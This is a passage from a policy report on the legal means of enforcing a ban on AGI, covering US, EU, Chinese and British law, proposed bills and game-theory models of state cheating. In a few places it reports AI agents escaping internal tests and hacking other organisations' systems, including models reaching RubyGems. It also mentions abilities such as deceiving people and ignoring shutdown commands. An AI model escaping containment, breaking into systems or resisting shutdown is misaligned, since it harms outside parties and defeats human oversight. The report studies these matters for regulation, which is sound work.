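*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Skadden, 2026) suggests that the order could become a foundation for stronger oversight. That seems right for staff and expertise, since an agency that has tested many models will be better at spotting an illegal one. But the tests come after training, when a ban on creating AGI would already have failed. A test of hacking ability also shows little about whether a model can replace an accountant.

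The table sorts these powers by the most they could do for a ban.

| What it can do | Power | Use for a ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield information | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, subpoenas and inspections | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Yield information | FTC company reports | Answers about chips and training | Relies mostly on the company's own account |
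| Yield information | Securities disclosure and whistleblower rules | Evidence of large investments or deception | Covers harm to investors, not dangerous research |
| Yield information | June 2026 order and CAISI tests | Hacking and weapons tests | Voluntary, and after training |
| Stop an activity | Defense Production Act, Title I | Moving chips to other work | No recent precedent for halting an industry's work |
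| Stop an activity | IEEPA | Banning foreign deals and chip rentals | Probably can't stop domestic training |
| Stop an activity | Export controls | Blocking shipments of chips or secret weights | Can't stop domestic training or, usually, publication |
| Stop an activity | FTC lawsuits | Deletion of a particular model | Requires likely injury to consumers |
| Stop an activity | Foreign-investment review | Blocking a purchase | Needs a foreign investor |
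| Only raise the cost | Federal contract conditions | Loss of government business | Companies can do without it |

Existing law gives US agencies stronger powers to gather information about AI development than to stop it. A president who wanted a ban could probably find out within months who was training which models, and could slow the spread of chips abroad. Stopping OpenAI or Anthropic from training its next model would require either the company's agreement or a new law.

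### Speech, rulemaking, searches and property

A new law would still have to be constitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two possible policies: requiring official approval before a company releases a model, and imposing secrecy rules on AI research. Mark and Scher think both could survive in court if Congress drafts them carefully, though the secrecy rules would be harder to defend.

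The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anybody hears it. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, because people can read and discuss an algorithm, whereas only a computer can use weights.

The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules so that he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, and a federal court agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court limited its ruling to source code and did not extend it to object code, the version meant for machines. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

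A rule against publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, according to Mark and Scher. Courts presume such a rule unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A paper on making training 10% cheaper would hardly qualify, even if a hundred such papers would eventually make a ban unenforceable.

Mark and Scher's best model for secrecy rules is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research even when a private scientist does it. In 1979, a trial judge blocked a magazine's article about the hydrogen bomb for about six months. But bomb design is a much narrower subject than the research listed in Article VIII of the draft treaty, which includes ways to run AI more efficiently. Congress would have a better chance in court with a short list of specific techniques.

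Scientists can also withhold results voluntarily. In 1940 physicists in America kept secret a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The First Amendment doesn't prevent voluntary secrecy, and AI companies already hide many of their methods for commercial reasons.

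Limits on compute are legally safer than limits on research. They apply to what a company does with its machines, and a court would probably treat a training run above 10^24 FLOP as conduct rather than speech. The legal risk of requiring permission to release a finished model falls between the two. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow this requirement as an administrative restraint. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such permission systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

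**Rulemaking.** Presidents can't fill gaps in the law by decree. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court would decide what a phrase like "frontier model" meant.

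Even with a clear statute, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher warn that this may be too slow for AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let an official lower its compute thresholds immediately. To match that, Congress would have to write the initial limits into law and expressly let an agency tighten them at short notice. Congress should also define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because someone who loses an entitlement usually has a right to a hearing.

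**Searches.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because inspectors only have to show that the visit follows a reasonable general plan. Some closely regulated industries must admit inspectors without a warrant, but by 2015 the Court had recognised only four: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. AI companies wouldn't qualify today, but they might after some years of licensing and inspection under a law passed by Congress.

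The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property that it takes. Forbidding a harmful use of property usually doesn't count as taking it. Kansas paid its brewers nothing when it banned alcohol in the 1880s, although their breweries lost most of their value. A limit on training should therefore cost the government little in compensation, but it would have to pay for any chips it confiscated. A million H100s would cost $30 billion new, at $30,000 each, although used ones would be worth less. Trade secrets can also be property, as the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data, so passing a company's methods to China could lead to a very large claim.

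### How an agreement would become American law

An American president could commit the country to a ban in several ways. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. A majority in each house of Congress can also approve an agreement, as Congress did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. This is easier in the Senate but also requires the House's approval.

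A president can also sign an executive agreement alone. This would be the fastest method but also the weakest, partly because the next president could cancel the agreement. A 1961 law also forbids the government from committing to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way unless the Senate consents to a treaty or Congress passes a law. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI model is an armament, but the law would be hard to avoid if the ban covered military data centres. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement with Iran that ended Americans' lawsuits, but in the tariff case it called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

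Even a treaty that wins 67 Senate votes may bind only the government. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a treaty isn't enforceable in American courts unless it was written to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. In practice a ban would need such a law, because prosecutors can't charge a company with a crime that exists only in a treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long it can take to carry out a treaty through domestic law. The Senate consented in April 1997, Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. During a three-year delay, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given AI ability 27-fold if they kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year. An AI treaty should therefore take effect only after both countries have passed their domestic laws,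 or Congress should pass the US law first.

Later changes would raise the same problem. Members of the treaty that protects the ozone layer meet regularly to adjust its rules, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that American judges couldn't enforce one of their decisions as law. If the Coalition Technical Body halved a compute threshold, American companies could ignore the change until an American agency adopted it.

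### Could foreign inspectors enter a private company?

No existing US statute would let Chinese officials inspect OpenAI without the company's consent. American law doesn't generally forbid a company from inviting foreign officials into its offices, but showing a Chinese inspector controlled technology would count as exporting it to China. The Commerce Department would therefore have to license the visit or write an exemption.

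Congress has allowed foreign inspections before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years outside a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. The factory depended on military contracts, so Hercules had good reason to cooperate.

The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide, because it covers ordinary businesses. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, American officials must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, the Senate insisted on a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. That could be a serious obstacle for an AI treaty. If an intercepted message led China to suspect a secret training run, it would have to show an American judge the evidence, and it might prefer to keep its source secret.

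The same law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. American negotiators would surely want that right in an AI agreement, and so would China. Both governments regard frontier AI as vital to national security, so either could use it to keep inspectors out of the most important sites.

International inspectors usually have legal immunity, so a company couldn't easily sue one who stole its training methods. The US chemical weapons law lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an inspector steals their secrets. Congress could do the same for AI companies, but the claims could be very large, because a single frontier company's methods might be worth many billions of dollars.

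Whole-lab inspection would be the hardest measure to authorise by warrant. A search warrant covers a particular place and particular things, but inspectors would have permanent access to every message and log. Congress could avoid this problem by licensing frontier companies and large chip clusters, and making consent to inspection a condition of the licence. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but it also wrote that a government may generally require access in return for a permit. A company that objected could give up its licence, but it would also have to give up its large clusters.

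## What could the EU, Britain and China do, and what new laws are proposed?

Unlike American agencies, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can tell a company to take an AI model off the market, and fine the company if it refuses, without going to court first. China's government can do much the same, often without a written order. But the written rules in both places deal mainly with what companies offer the public, whereas a ban on AGI would have to stop them from building it. An American bill and a British bill would try to do that.

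### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out how the Commission's AI Office can enforce them:

- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- test a model, and require access to it for that purpose (Article 92)
- tell a company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
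- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

Companies have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve. Crossing it only brings extra duties, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a tenth of that level.

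A fine of 3% of annual sales is about eleven days' sales. A company that expected to sell a replacement for most human workers would probably pay it. Losing the European market would hurt the company more, since the EU has about 450 million people, but it would keep the weights and could still sell the model elsewhere and offer Europeans a different one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made this point to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and would rather know which powers could prevent the next incident.

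The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and opened a channel for whistleblowers. In September, after AI agents at several companies had broken into other organisations' systems, a spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

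OpenAI and Anthropic then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

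Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but the early record shows how much the system depends on companies reporting their own accidents. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software.

### Models that never leave the company

The agents in the hacking cases escaped during internal tests, and whether the law covers such tests is the most important question for a ban. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole period in which a company would create AGI.

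The Commission, however, told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pretraining run. Other parts of the Act support this reading. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, and it would normally know this before training ends. Stan (2026) also reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that officials can evaluate models before release.

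Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when something goes on sale. If a company eventually sells its model in Europe, officials can ask afterwards how it handled the risks during training, so the disagreement is partly about timing. The case is harder if the company keeps the model for itself.

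Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally. The Act could then apply to an unreleased AGI if OpenAI's staff in Europe used it or its output. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to its products and don't affect people's rights. On either reading, the Commission probably couldn't regulate an AGI that only did AI research in California, unless the company also sold something based on it in Europe.

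Bloomberg's sources think the hacks might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic reached the EU's courts and they agreed, the AI Act would cover the training of any model whose developer planned to sell it in Europe. The case would still be about safety. The code of practice that accompanies the Act concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it would not prohibit an obedient system that put accountants out of work. A ban on AGI would need a new European law, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

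### China's rules, and its informal control

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot or other generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the rules with six other agencies and runs the system. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

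Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The tests check for problems such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Both a simple chatbot and a model able to do any desk job could pass them.

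The measures also have a gap like the one in the AI Act. They don't apply to a company or institute that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China. As the measures are written, Beijing could therefore use registration to block an AGI product, but not to stop a laboratory from building one.

Other parts of the government have some say, including the industry, science and public security ministries, the economic planning commission and the army. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that none of them is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI. The people who know how to test models and the officials with authority are often different people, as they are in the United States. An AGI ban would need one body in each country with both the ability to test models and the authority to act.

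China's leaders don't always need a written rule to stop a company's plans. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. The Communist Party has committees inside big technology companies, and state funds hold small stakes with board seats in some of them. If Beijing told DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop a training run, the company would very likely comply, and it couldn't expect a court to help it resist.

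China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is probably the closest precedent. Like AI training, mining uses large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the computing power behind Bitcoin fell from over 40% in May to almost nothing in July, then rose back above 20% by September. Many miners were apparently operating in secret by then. The estimates relied on internet addresses that miners could disguise, so some may never have stopped.

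AI training should be easier to suppress than mining, since far fewer organisations can do it and each needs its chips to work closely together. But even though China's government sincerely wanted its mining ban to work, outsiders who trusted the July figures would have wrongly concluded that the ban had worked almost perfectly.

An AI agreement would have to allow for a government that secretly broke it. Suppose that Chinese companies stopped releasing new models and sent their training specialists home. Foreigners would see the same thing whether Beijing had ordered a halt or had moved the best people and chips to a military site, because a government that can quietly stop a company can also make it work in secret. China's control over its companies would therefore make a ban easier to carry out, but other countries would still need inspections and chip records to check that it was being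 kept.

China could make those inspections easier by publishing the ban as a law that named the responsible agency and set penalties. Inspectors could then ask to see particular orders, licences and prosecutions, and Chinese managers would know they were allowed to answer, though the law wouldn't prove compliance.

### Britain without an AI law

Britain has no statute on advanced AI. The governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025), but the government hasn't introduced a bill. Holmes (2026), a member of the House of Lords who wants an AI bill, calls the present approach voluntary and "partial" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*. AISI has no legal power to test models without the developers' consent.

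The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block or put conditions on deals in sensitive industries, including AI. They first blocked a deal under the Act in 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. They can also control exports of some chips and software. Neither power lets them stop a company from training its own model in its own data centre.

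The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would probably let the British government close a data centre or take it over temporarily. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament can do. Parliament has to approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No government has ever used this power. It might be suitable for stopping a runaway AI system, but not for enforcing a ban that lasts decades.

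Britain could influence AI development more through the people who work there than through its chips. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, so a British law could affect it even if it trained its models abroad.

### Countries that supply chips and machines

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan can't stop anyone from using the chips they already have. They can restrict the supply of new ones through export licences, and all four have laws for this:

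- The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and has since restricted some older ones.
- Japan has required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023.
- Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.
- South Korea classes advanced memory-chip technology as a national core technology and can block its transfer abroad.

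Taiwan's export licences would work fastest, because halting its chip exports would slow data centre construction within months. A Dutch halt to exports of chipmaking machines would take years to have its full effect, because factories could keep using the machines they already own. Those machines do, however, need ASML's spare parts and engineers.

These countries have used their controls mostly against China, often under American pressure. A ban would require them to refuse unmonitored buyers in the United States too. Their laws might allow this on security grounds, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be unlikely to refuse such buyers unless Washington had joined the ban and asked them to.

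### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. It would fill the largest gap in American law by letting the government stop a company from training a model in the United States.

The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier summary used the phrase "match or exceed", so the permanent ban may no longer cover systems that only match human performance, which would include many kinds of AGI.

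The pause would cover more of them. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 times the threshold. But a company with 1,000 H100s could train for about nine months and stay below it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, by about spring 2027 a developer could match GPT-5's original performance while staying below the threshold (3^1.7 ≈ 6.6), unless the new regulator lowered it.

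That regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, led by a member of the president's cabinet and advised by a board of experts. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions.

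The length of the pause would depend heavily on politics. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. If "fully staffed" includes a confirmed head, senators could extend the pause for years by refusing to vote. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and write weak rules. Tying the end of the pause to evidence about safety would be better, although nobody has yet agreed what that evidence should be.

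The department would monitor models for as long as they exist. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removal would be hard to certify because engineers can't delete a capability the way they delete a file. They can train a model not to use it, but further training often brings it back. Destroying the model is more reliable if the department can find every copy, which it can't do once somebody has published the weights.

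A person who broke the proposed ban could get up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business.

Dissolving a company would frighten investors more than a fine of a few per cent, but it can't be reversed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed after it was convicted of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks. They would also have to secure the models' weights first, because a dissolved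 company's assets normally go to its creditors or a buyer.

The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to stop it from being built elsewhere. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The mandatory American pause wouldn't depend on an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to that.

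The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives it "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to pass even modest rules on AI. Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants a deal with China, praised its sponsors but asked for something "more measured". If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

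A US Senate bill from 2025 takes a less drastic approach. According to congress.wiki's summary, it would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation before deployment, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. A company with tens of billions in revenue could treat the minimum fine, $365 million a year, as a cost of doing business. The evaluation would also take place after the system had been trained.

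### The British bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill gives much more detail on how a ban would work. ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

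ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security by being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Unlike the American bill, the definition doesn't compare the system with human workers.

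Two other parts of the draft come closer to covering AGI. The first is a list of "precursor skills" that developers must not deliberately improve by a material amount. One is obtaining money independently, including through "revenue-generating activity", on a scale that would pay for infrastructure, services or staff. An AI that could run a profitable business by itself would have this skill, so training a model to do so could be a crime, even if the model was perfectly obedient.

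The second is a ban on automating AI research. It applies when an AI system works with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which suggests that a leading company might already be close to breaking such a law. But a company could try to comply by having an employee approve each stage, perhaps without understanding much of it.

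Both offences could bring life imprisonment. Reckless disregard of the risk of creating superintelligence would be enough to convict a developer, even without intent to create it. Companies would face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Courts would also have to confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction.

To find violations, the Home Secretary would keep a public register of major suppliers of computing power. The suppliers would record who used their computing power, how much they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, what for. Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable hour without a warrant if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences. They wouldn't need any suspicion if the company had duties under the monitoring rules. Inspectors could also test a model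 and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass.

The Home Secretary could also suspend an activity if they reasonably believed somebody was breaking the law or was likely to. An emergency direction wouldn't require that belief. The minister could issue one to stop a company if a model's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level. It would last up to six months and could be renewed. The draft sets up no special appeal, so a company would have to seek judicial review. These powers are much faster than any American agency's, but they put a great deal of trust in one politician.

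The draft would bind the Crown, so a secret government project would be as illegal as a private one. Few other proposals are so explicit about this. It would also apply when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happened in Britain, so DeepMind's researchers in London would still be covered if they used a data centre in Iowa, though not if they moved to California.

Some of the drafting still needs work. For example, the clause that punishes developers for ignoring safety precautions refers to the wrong subsection. More importantly, the draft has no compute threshold and leaves most of the precautions to later regulations, so developers couldn't tell from the bill alone which training runs would be legal.

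### What the bills would add

| Law or bill | What officials could stop | Does it reach work inside a company? | Harshest penalty | Would it stop AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | Disputed | 3% of turnover | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Release to the Chinese public | No, though informal orders can | Suspension of the service | No |
| Sanders and Casar | Training with 10^25 FLOP or more, for now, and superintelligence permanently | Yes | 20 years in prison, or dissolution | Mostly, while the pause lasts |
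| ControlAI | Superintelligence, automated AI research and gains in precursor skills | Yes, if much of the work is in Britain | Life in prison | Probably, though indirectly |

A good national law would combine the American bill's numerical threshold, which a developer can check before training, with the British bill's inspectors, suspension orders and rule against automating AI research, which would still apply after better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete. It should also specify whether employers may keep replacing people with existing models. Neither bill would prevent this if those models fell outside its definition of superintelligence.

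An international agreement would also need national laws that let foreign inspectors in. The British draft would let the Home Secretary appoint anyone to test a model, and that could include a foreign expert. Sanders and Casar want agreements with other countries, but their published summary doesn't mention foreign inspections. If Congress passed their bill and the United States then signed a treaty, Congress would probably have to legislate again before a Chinese inspector could enter an American laboratory.

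## What would stop a state from cheating, leaving or staying out?

A government can exempt its own secret programme from a law against AGI, repeal the law later, or never pass one. No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise to the other, so a ban would last only while each government thought it was better off keeping the ban than breaking it.

### A small model of cheating

Suppose that a government is considering a secret project to build AGI. Let G be the value of success, L the loss if other countries catch the project in time to stop it, and p the chance that they do. On average the project is worth

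(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive whenever p is less than G ÷ (G + L). The table assumes a punishment of $1 trillion, more than three times the Russian central-bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022. The table's values for success are invented.

| Value of success | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 91% |
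| $100 trillion | 99% |

Sanctions of this size would protect an ordinary treaty quite well. But a system that could do most of the world's paid work might plausibly be worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. If the chance of detection were only 50%, the punishment would have to cost a state as much as it stood to gain by cheating, and no trade sanction could cost it that much.

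Inspectors also have to find the project before the state gains from it. If they have a 5% chance of finding it in any month, they have a 46% chance of finding a project that takes a year (1 − 0.95^12) but only a 14% chance for one that takes three months.

The answer changes if the government thinks its own project might destroy it. Let q be the chance of that, and suppose the government values its survival at $200 trillion, roughly ten years of China's output. If the prize is G, success is then worth (1 − q) × G − q × $200 trillion. With q at 10% and a prize of $10 trillion, success is worth minus $11 trillion, so the government wouldn't build the system even if nobody was watching. With a prize of $100 trillion, success is worth plus $70 trillion, and the government would still go ahead unless the chance of detection was about 99%.

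Fear also deters a government much less if it thinks its rival is cheating. Suppose it believes the rival's project already has an 8% chance of destroying everybody. Its own project would then add only two percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of $4 trillion, against an expected gain of $9 trillion from the smaller prize, so the government would join the race.

Game theorists would call this a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, explains that in a stag hunt each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Inspectors have an easier job in a stag hunt because they mainly have to reassure governments that want to comply anyway.

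Scher and colleagues argue that states have no real incentive to cheat because everyone would lose a race to superintelligence. That argument deters cheating only if leaders accept it. It is also weaker for AGI than for superintelligence, because a government that expected to get an obedient system, able to do most jobs but not to overpower anyone, would expect most of the benefits with little of the danger.

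### Why a pause might get harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how these incentives change over time. The model has two countries that have stopped improving their AI. Each scores 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6.

The only penalty for cheating in this model is that the other country restarts its own programme, which brings both down to 1.0. Cheating therefore scores 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which falls to 2.5 when p is 32%. The detection rate required of inspectors is this low because Gan assumes that successful cheating is worth only slightly more than cooperating. If success were worth 10, p would have to be 83%. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind these scores.

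The model is more useful for estimating how much time there would be to respond to cheating. The weaker country starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as it gets closer. During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. If their computing power doubles every six months, a weaker country that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7.

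Inspectors would have to find cheats faster and faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Other assumptions move that date a long way:

- If the injured country takes two months to restart, it falls to 10.9 months.
- If monitoring costs half as much, it rises to 31.8 months.
- If both countries do the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the date rises to 25.5 months.
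- If the weaker country has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement works at the original price.

These dates aren't forecasts, but the mechanism behind them is believable. That mechanism is a problem for the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and it strengthens the case for letting the draft treaty's Council cap chip production, which would slow the growth that shortens Gan's response time.

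Deterring a government from cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of detection, such a government would succeed 68% of the time. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone could hardly accept that failure rate, but reducing it to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

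Gan also models a much higher risk, an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart, and the rival would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only until month 10.4. A very dangerous race makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes the threat to race an empty one, so a ban would need other penalties.

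### Embargoes, sanctions and lost benefits

The international plans are vague about penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detecting cheating but don't say what response would deter it. Scher and colleagues expect governments to begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and to appeal to the UN Security Council.

An embargo on chips and chip-making machines would work best against a country that has few of either. It would do little to stop a secret project that already had working chips, because the project could finish training its AI before the embargo had much effect.

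Scher and colleagues discuss the harsher approach of dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this because they think inspectors could track the chips instead, and because people would lose the AI they already use. That choice is reasonable only if other governments are prepared to act within weeks of a finding that a country has broken the agreement.

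Economic sanctions usually take years to work. The UN first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted limits in 2015. Despite some of the widest sanctions ever imposed on a large country, Russia's economy shrank by only a little over 1% in 2022 and grew again the next year. Sanctions on China or the United States would also hurt the countries that imposed them. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals that many industries need, and the two countries agreed to a truce.

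Members could also suspend a state's access to shared benefits, such as safe AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates help their members use nuclear and chemical technology peacefully, and suggests sharing safe AI in the same way. A country that relied on foreign data centres for its hospitals would have a good reason to comply. Suspension would not deter the United States or China, because they would be supplying most of the benefits.

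### Sabotage and military force

Article XII of the draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, who is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government taking such action would have to treat force as a last resort, publish its aims, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. It couldn't take territory or change another country's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate for an attack that follows the rules.

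The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. They put theirs in writing because they think a clear threat deters better. They cite two attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

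The legal basis is doubtful. The UN Charter forbids countries from using force against each other except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on self-defence and argues that the speed of the threat may justify striking first. Lawyers disagree about whether a country may act before an attack, but even those who say yes usually require the attack to be imminent. A training run isn't an armed attack, and its results might be harmless. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

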